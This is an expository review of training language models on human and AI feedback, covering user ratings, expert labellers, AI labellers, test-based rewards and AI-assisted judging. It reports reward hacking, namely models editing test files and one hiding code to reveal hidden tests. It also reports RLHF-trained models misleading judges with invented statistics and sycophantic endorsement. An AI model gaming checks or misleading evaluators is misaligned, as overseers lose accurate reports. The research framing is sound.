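|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the user's complaint improved results on short questions but worsened them on longer, more detailed tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback.

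GPT-4 awarded these scores. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such judges are biased against feedback. They made 2,000 faulty answers by adding each of four kinds of error separately to 500 good ones. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost the inactivity condition, so it would have deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

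| Share of faults repaired | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They next looked only at cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the error and the answer written without it did not. A strong language model asked to pick the better answer should always have picked the fixed one. For the real complaints, it did so in 34% of cases with the larger model's answers and 54% with the smaller model's. Models were also worse at judging errors that they could not fix without help. If that is generally true, automatic tests undervalue feedback when it adds something the model lacks.

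The evidence is stronger for the planted errors than for the real complaints. A language model also decided whether a fault had been repaired, and its decisions agreed well with a human check on the planted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). An answer can also satisfy a complaint but be worse in other respects, in which case the judge may have been right to prefer the alternative. The models in this study only revised individual answers, whereas Liu and colleagues had tested whether models could learn something lasting from feedback.

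Feedback should change how a chatbot treats everyone only if it applies to other users. One person may ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 48% of the real complaints they collected contained something that should apply to everyone with the same question. Training on all complaints alike would teach the chatbot to apply many individual preferences to everyone.

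Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model itself work out which parts of its answer a reply refers to. They calculate the probability of each word in the original answer twice, once as usual and once with the user's reply in view. The update for word yᵢ depends on

Aᵢ = ln(probability of yᵢ with the reply in view / probability of yᵢ without it)

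In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the word "water" had a probability of 0.8 before the complaint and 0.2 after it. Then A is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in that place. The word "YES" still has a high probability after the complaint, so training does not penalize it, whereas a thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer.

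After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five tests, though mostly by one to three percentage points. A smaller model gained 8 points on a test of general helpfulness and lost about 1 point on difficult technical questions. However, language models judged several of the tests. The method moves the model toward what it would have written itself if it had seen the user's reply, rather than training it to imitate the original answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote.

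Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the vegan pasta problem directly. Their system, SLIFT, splits each reply into parts and asks whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy each part:

- If so, the part is a "Fix", such as the correction of a false statement. One component of the model, the Generalist, learns it as default behaviour.
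- If only some correct answers would satisfy it, the part is a "Spec", such as a wish for an analogy with cooking. A separate component, the Specialist, learns when to suggest such a refinement and when to leave the answer alone.
- If the part gives no reliable direction, as when the user moves on and asks for a poem, it is "Null" and the model learns nothing from it.

SLIFT did well on two benchmarks of learning from feedback, one of which uses simulated users. Its weakness is that the model sorts the replies itself. If the model does not know that a statement is false, it may treat the correction as a matter of personal taste, and the findings of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that models are least reliable on such errors.

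The studies differ more on how to use and measure users' replies than on the replies themselves. A reply often contains information that can be used to fix the answer it refers to. To improve a model with thousands of replies, developers have to separate corrections from preferences, and to check whether that worked, they need judges who can recognise a correction. People who know the subject would be better judges than another language model, but much more expensive.

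### Coding assistants and the code that users keep

As programmers type, a coding assistant suggests the next piece of code, which they accept with a key press or ignore. Each suggestion therefore produces a label without extra effort. If users accept about a quarter of suggestions, each choice carries up to 0.82 bits of information, about 70 times as much as the presence or absence of a heart.

But a rejection does not show what the programmer wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a coding assistant at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that users end up with. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. Whatever is there at that point becomes the example to imitate, whether the user accepted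 the suggestion, edited it or wrote something else. A language model trims the example to the part needed when the suggestion was made, and another check removes unsuitable examples.

With this training, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement carried over to programmers outside the company, and performance kept rising with more data.

The final code is closer to a demonstration than to approval, and the programmers who supply it are experts in the task. They also have a reason to get it right, because they have to work with the result, whereas a chatbot user who gives a heart to a pleasant but false answer may never learn that it was false. Programmers still leave mistakes in their code, and they can accept incorrect suggestions. Acceptance has some of the same weaknesses as a thumbs up if a company optimizes for it, because a suggestion only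 has to look right for the second or two the programmer takes to decide.

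## Expert and non-expert judges of language-model answers

Besides collecting ratings from users, AI companies pay people to read language models' answers carefully and judge them. At first the companies mostly hired non-specialists, whom they tested and instructed. More recently they have also recruited large numbers of doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

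In 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to supply the labels (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers that the model had written. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model.

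OpenAI picked the contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged toxic, violent or political text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to sensitive requests. OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and on the ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the replies. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

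Those who passed received training and detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The instructions explained what made an answer helpful, truthful or harmless, and what to do when these qualities conflicted. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A labeller who followed the instructions could therefore rank the same two answers one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation.

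For each request, a labeller saw between four and nine answers. The form asked for a quality score from 1 to 7 for each answer and for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeller then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. This is very different from what the Tetris trainers did:

| | TAMER's Tetris trainers | InstructGPT's labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Included people with no computer science background | Screening test |
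| Instructions | A short briefing: get the highest score | Detailed written rules and a chat room for questions |
| Time per judgement | About a second | Probably minutes, with several answers to read |
| Form of the label | "Good" or "bad" for the latest move | Scores, yes-or-no answers and a ranking |

A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Without ties, a ranking of nine answers can carry up to log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, while a key press carries at most one bit. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model fit its training data too closely and predicted new comparisons less well. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for one request together.

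### Agreement in 73% of comparisons

Two labellers preferred the same answer 72.6% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each labeller finds it with probability a, and that labellers make mistakes independently. Two of them then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which is 0.726 when a is about 0.84. On these assumptions, about one label in six is wrong. The true share could be higher, because labellers who make the same mistake also agree. It could also be lower, because two people who prefer different endings to a story may both be right.

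A second group of contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the first group, although they had not taken the screening test. OpenAI had designed that test largely to find people who recognise harmful text, which agreement between labellers does not measure. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had learned more than the particular preferences of its own labellers. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so training the labellers more would probably not have removed most of their disagreement.

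To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so the training data rarely showed where people disagreed.

Careful instructions can also introduce an error that all labellers share. OpenAI instructed its labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the labellers had rewarded hedging too often and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

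### Three minutes to find the mistake

InstructGPT's labellers could skip requests that required expertise they lacked, but skipping requests does not help with wrong answers that look right to them. Training on approval may make such answers more common, just as it taught a simulated robot hand to appear to grasp objects.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on reading and programming. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes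 to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

The judges evaluated each model's answers from before and after it was trained on a stand-in for human approval. In the reading task, the stand-in was one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly used two or three simple tests to check programs.

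| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often afterward. In the first column, people's verdicts after training were less accurate than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

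Carelessness does not explain it either. People used the full three minutes in the reading task with both versions and earned $3 for a correct verdict, or up to $60 an hour. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models argued consistently and backed their wrong answers with convincing but invented statistics or selective quotations. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed all of their tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%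 of the official tests, and evaluators could easily find its error.

All the evaluators had relevant skills, so the experiment did not compare experts with non-experts. The evaluators had little time, whereas the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

### Faults in the training set-up

The main objection is to how Wen and colleagues trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the reading passages short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on how convincing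 it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased. When they shortened and removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

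Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because people who judge long texts in practice also cannot check everything. This is a fair description of many labellers, but a company training a model would normally let the model read the passage.

The critique leaves some questions open because Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models and did not ask people to judge it. The same fault was milder in the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

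Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about what usually happens when companies train models on human judgements. They are better evidence about the judges, because real people with relevant skills and a financial incentive approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some support to the concern about training. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, but on one of the tests the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims.

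### What non-experts notice and what they miss

People need no special training to say whether an answer is clear to them. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists found language models' answers clearer, more encouraging and more respectful than those from professional therapists. But the users still strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist, and the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for more than general information.

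People with different amounts of training can also agree about which of two answers is better but disagree about the facts. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience judged physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found a factual error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
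| Advanced | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Expert | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The evaluators agreed closely on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For factual errors, alpha was only 0.49. The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more than the advanced evaluator. Preferences were unusually easy to agree on because the physicians' answers were nearly always better. A beginner's preferences might be less reliable if both answers were good.

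Patients may also trust answers that experts consider less accurate. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten people called ChatGPT's answers trustworthy in every case. Experts gave the answers an average accuracy score of 4.3 in two scenarios but only 3.7 in another. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors gave the models higher marks for accuracy than for other qualities, while the relatives of sick children gave similar marks for all qualities. The relatives may have rated their general impression instead of each quality separately, or the differences may have been too small for the statistical test to detect.

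In emotional support, even the tone of an answer can hide what matters to a specialist. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who wanted to vent or get advice. The model answered each post three times, once normally, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers looked for answers that endorsed the writer's view of events. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite, an answer can sympathise without agreeing that the friend acted out of spite.

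When acting as a friend, the model endorsed people's views more often than usual and offered fewer alternative interpretations. As a therapist, it endorsed their views less often and offered more alternatives. Lay raters found the two styles similarly helpful and desirable. When both clinically trained raters had identified an endorsement, a majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time, but they correctly reported the absence of one 86% of the time. Training a chatbot on such ratings would do little to discourage it from endorsing what people already believe.

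This does not show that the endorsements did harm. Chi and colleagues analysed only the first answer in each conversation and did not follow what happened to the people afterwards. Some of the endorsements may also have been accurate, since friends do sometimes cancel out of spite.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in judgments of conversations between people. Three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) read 200 conversations in which one person supported another. They rated 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter gave advice or showed understanding. The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58 on weighted kappa, a similar measure of agreement. The crowdworkers' ratings were less reliable. They were also little closer to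 the experts' ratings on the qualities where experts agreed more with each other. The correlation between expert-expert agreement and expert-crowdworker agreement was only 0.17.

Non-experts do not always agree with experts about style either. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowdworkers' ratings of summaries matched experts' ratings poorly for coherence, consistency and relevance, and agreement on fluency was below chance. But the experts gave most summaries high marks for fluency, and when nearly all marks are high, a few disagreements can make this kind of agreement score very low.

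There is less evidence about code. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the judges of the code were students, not professional programmers, so the study does not show how many more faulty programs professionals would have caught.

Some of these differences may come from effort instead of knowledge. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers from AI assistants, and each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32). The researchers suggest that the crowdworkers may have known too little about the subjects or spent too little time on each answer. A company can pay workers to spend more time, but it cannot quickly give them expert knowledge such as a doctor's.

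Companies could also select people for how well they reason. Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten people a reasoning test and then had them check GPT-4's answers twice. High scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts, and low scorers 45%. But tossing a coin for each verdict would give about 50%, so the low scorers' figure is doubtful. Another weakness is that the "expert" answers came from a single doctoral student.

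### How often physicians disagree

Expert labels are also an imperfect standard if experts disagree. The largest evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers. Physicians decided whether an answer met a given criterion, such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

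That sounds like a high level of agreement, but much of it could occur by chance. The physicians decided that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who said "yes" that often at random would disagree in

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.35

or 35% of cases. If every case had exactly two judges, the physicians' agreement on the scale from chance to perfect would be 1 − 0.225 / 0.354, or about 0.36. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. This must be a different measure, because a dispute in 22.5% of cases leaves agreement in the other 77.5%.

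Replacing the worst physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Consistent differences between individuals, such as one physician being stricter than another, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, though they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged.

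Physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or bad and disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of a dispute more than doubled when the user's question was ambiguous or lacked important information, but did not change when medicine had no certain answer. More detailed questions might therefore reduce some disagreements, but missing information explained only about 3% of the total variation.

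Medical experts disagree about diagnoses as well as chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed breast biopsies correctly 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the experts agreed well about whether a supporter gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly about whether a reply interpreted the other person's feelings (0.29). Experts seem to label most consistently when the question is about something they can point to in the text.

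A company can settle these disputes by majority vote, but Davani and colleagues found that majority votes can erase important differences between labellers. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites their research and treats disagreement between experts as something to study instead of noise to remove. Most HealthBench cases have only two physicians, so a vote cannot settle a dispute between them.

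### The market for expert labels

By 2025, AI companies had started to doubt that ordinary ratings would make chatbots much more useful. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a magazine report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) republished, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

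One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023 and valued at $10 billion in 2025. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. That would pay for about three hours of the writing work described in Ifeng's report, which was advertised at $45 an hour. Rates for doctors and lawyers are harder to establish. The blog SmarterArticles, in *The Redundant Expert* (2026), puts some above £100 an hour, but this is weak evidence of what most specialists earn.

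Many of these workers need the income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a reporter who had worked for Meta.

Ifeng's report follows a writer, whom it calls Katya, who had lost work to AI. On her first project for Mercor, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and long lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project stopped two days after she joined. On the next one, she rated chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She began on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Professionals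 may not label carefully under such conditions, and they cannot tell from their professional background what a learner in Vietnam found helpful.

A simple calculation shows how much the change from general labellers to specialists can cost. The times and wages below are illustrative.

| For 50,000 labels | General labeller | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time | 2,500 hours | 25,000 hours |
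| Pay per hour | $15 | $100 |
| Total cost | $37,500 | $2.5 million |

The specialist labels cost about 67 times as much, with extra time accounting for a factor of 10 and higher pay for a factor of 6.7. The total would be $250,000 if the specialists took only three minutes per label, and $375,000 if the general labellers took 30 minutes. None of these studies separated the effects of time and expertise well enough to show which is the better purchase. However, Wen and colleagues' correct answers came from readers with no time limit, which suggests that more time alone can improve judgments considerably.

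Mercor says it pays out more than $2.5 million a day, so a large AI company can afford even that much. A smaller company with $37,500 would have to choose between 50,000 general labels and 750 specialist ones.

Another option is to ask 67 general labellers the same question for the price of one specialist and take the majority answer. As with the votes in Pref-GUIDE, this works only if most people can recognise the better answer. With the most misleading model in Wen and colleagues' reading task, people were right only 41.5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the majority of 67 such people would be right about 8% of the time.

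### Whose preferences count

Expertise doesn't help in judging some qualities of an answer. Only the person who asked for a birthday poem knows whether it suits the recipient, and only a reader can say whether an explanation made sense to them. InstructGPT's labellers usually had to guess from the written request what the user wanted, without knowing where the answer would appear. Ratings from users avoid this guesswork, though they have other faults.

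Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT to follow the preferences of a particular group. Their contractors were mostly English-speaking and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the labels by writing the instructions, as did its customers by supplying most of the requests. Many of the early customers came through OpenAI employees' contacts. People who never used the system but might be affected by it had no say.

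A panel of specialists may be even narrower. Kumar and colleagues compared the crowdworkers with three experts, and Chi and colleagues took their clinical standard from a small group of trained raters. If experts share a professional habit, such as a preference for caution, a model trained on their labels will learn it as if it were a fact.

HealthBench shows that facts and preferences are difficult to separate. It attributes the physicians' disagreements partly to differences in risk tolerance and communication style. A physician knows better than a patient how likely a treatment is to cause side effects, but whether the benefit is worth the risk depends partly on what the patient cares about, which a physician can't learn from medical training.

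Adding more kinds of people to the panel would make it more representative, but a single model still could not satisfy them all. Ouyang and colleagues point out that when an answer mainly affects a minority, the average preference may be the wrong target, and the minority's judgements might deserve more weight. They suggest models that adapt to the preferences of different groups. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include and which preferences to refuse, such as a customer's wish to keep people on a website for as long as possible.

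Another option is to ask each group only about what it can judge. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people read the same chatbot answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm. The lay people rated whether they found the answers easy to understand, could act on them and trusted them. Their ratings of clarity could safely help train a chatbot. Rewarding trust is riskier, because the patients who asked about cancer screening trusted every answer, including those the experts had marked down.

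## Labels from AI models and automatic checks

Labels from specialists are expensive and often conflict, so AI companies look for ways to train with fewer human judgements. They can have a language model do the labelling, have a program check the answers, or give human judges an AI assistant. Each method still requires some human work and introduces its own errors into the training data.

### A model that labels by written principles

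Anthropic introduced training on AI labels in 2022, with a method called Constitutional AI. People wrote a short list of principles for good behaviour. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit the principles, then learned from the rewritten versions. Next, a model used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still labelled answers for helpfulness, so the project did not show how AI labels compare with human ones.

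Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made that comparison at Google. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In one task, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model compared summaries of Reddit posts:

1. It received a post, two summaries, and written instructions explaining what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete.
2. It wrote down its reasons for preferring one summary.
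3. The researchers recorded the probabilities that it would then answer "1" or "2".
4. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results.

Language models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the label averages the model's results from both orders. If the model gives a summary an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%. A reward model then learns from these labels as it would from human choices.

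Human evaluators judged answers from small models trained with each kind of label, and from a baseline model that had not learned from comparisons.

| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In a direct comparison of their summaries, evaluators preferred each model half the time. Both models had learned to write longer summaries than the baseline, which explains part of their success. A statistical correction for length lowered their win rates against the baseline to 59% and 61%.

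AI labels worked as well as human labels in training, even though they reflected human preferences less accurately. A reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted people's choices between summaries 74% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on human labels. People still decided what counted as a good summary through the instructions they gave the AI labeler. When Lee and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with detailed criteria and asked for reasons, the labels agreed with people only slightly more often (78% instead of 76%), but evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to those from the one-line version 59% of the time.

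### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of a label from published prices, without counting the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. More recent studies report larger savings. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares the cost of labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a conversation with two possible answers and a judgement of which is better.

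| Study | What one label covers | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two summaries of a post | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | A conversation and two answers | $1.30 | $0.01 |

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, $400 buys about 300 human examples or 39,000 synthetic ones. They trained three small language models on each kind of data and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers.

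The models became much more helpful with the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data and then stopped improving. When the budget rose to $1,000, one model's win rate fell from 88% to 79%, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence. The best human data made little difference at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. In summarising, human data never caught up. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for synthetic data at its best.

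This comparison is fair for the data a developer can buy, but not for human and AI judgement, because a language model wrote the conversations and answers in the synthetic data as well as the labels. The trained models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so they may have gained more from copying a capable assistant than from the labels.

The judge was also a language model. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, though they checked only 50 comparisons per task. Its instructions for summaries put brevity ahead of coverage, which may have favoured the models trained on synthetic data, because their summaries were less than half as long.

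Human data can also be poor. Training on one dataset, in which preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. A popular comment may be funny rather than helpful, and Banerjee and colleagues could not solve the problem by filtering the data.

### Errors that repeated votes do not remove

To reduce random errors, Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling model judge each pair of answers 32 times. On average, 92% of its votes about helpfulness matched its majority verdict. The model was therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong, because voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the votes share. The same limit applies to the votes of Pref-GUIDE's 50 models.

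People can correct some of these errors by guiding the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelling under human guidance matched reference labels more often than people working without AI tools did. The rates were 87% and 81% in uncontroversial cases, where there was a fact to look up, but only 77% and 76% in potentially controversial cases, where people might reasonably disagree.

### Tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics

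For some tasks, a computer can check the answer without human judgment. A programmer can write tests that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct result. A mathematician can state a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. During training, the model makes many attempts at each problem, the checker scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely.

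Automatic checks remove the labelling bottleneck because people work once per problem instead of once per attempt. Suppose programmers spend 30 minutes writing tests for each of 10,000 problems, and the model makes 1,000 attempts at each. Their 5,000 hours of work produce ten million labels, which would take 500,000 hours to produce by hand at three minutes each. The checks also don't become less accurate through fatigue, and they can reject a convincing argument that contains a mistake without anyone needing the expertise to spot it.

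A proof checker lets few errors through. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows as stated, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Tests are weaker because they cover only some of the possible inputs. If the tests for a sorting program contain three lists, a program that merely stores those three answers will pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained on programming tasks with tests as the only reward. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

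Automatic checks help much less with open-ended work. A program can check whether the code behind a research paper runs, but not whether the question was worth asking or the conclusion follows. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. It reports that when advanced AI agents wrote research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

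The rejections show that these agents could not yet do such research to the reviewers' standard. They don't show that the gap is growing, because that would require repeated measurements of both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with newer models. The lack of a checker is a plausible reason for the gap, but open-ended projects also tend to be longer and less well defined, which would make them harder even with a checker.

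The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers try to extend automatic grading to such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Mercor's contractors write such lists. A language model scores each attempt against the rubric. This is much cheaper than having a specialist read every attempt, but it is subject to the same errors as other AI labels, and the model being trained can neglect any quality that the rubric leaves out.

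### When AI help makes people better judges

Instead of replacing human judges, an AI assistant can point out flaws, find evidence or suggest answers. The person still gives the verdict.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online and not chosen for expertise. The questions covered specialist knowledge, long texts, factual claims and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini on its own answered 69% of them correctly, and the participants' majority answer was correct for 50%.

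The researchers then took the questions the model was least confident about. For each one, the model showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

| Questions on which the model was least confident | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% |
| People with help | 38.3% |
| The model alone | 37.7% |

With help, people did ten points better, but they only about matched the model. The difference between 38.3% and 37.7% is less than one of the test's 122 questions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. People improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching mistakes. They also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

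Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the difficult parts to people. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening, so nobody judged the AI's behavior. Someone has to check that answering the smaller questions also answers the original one.

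In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

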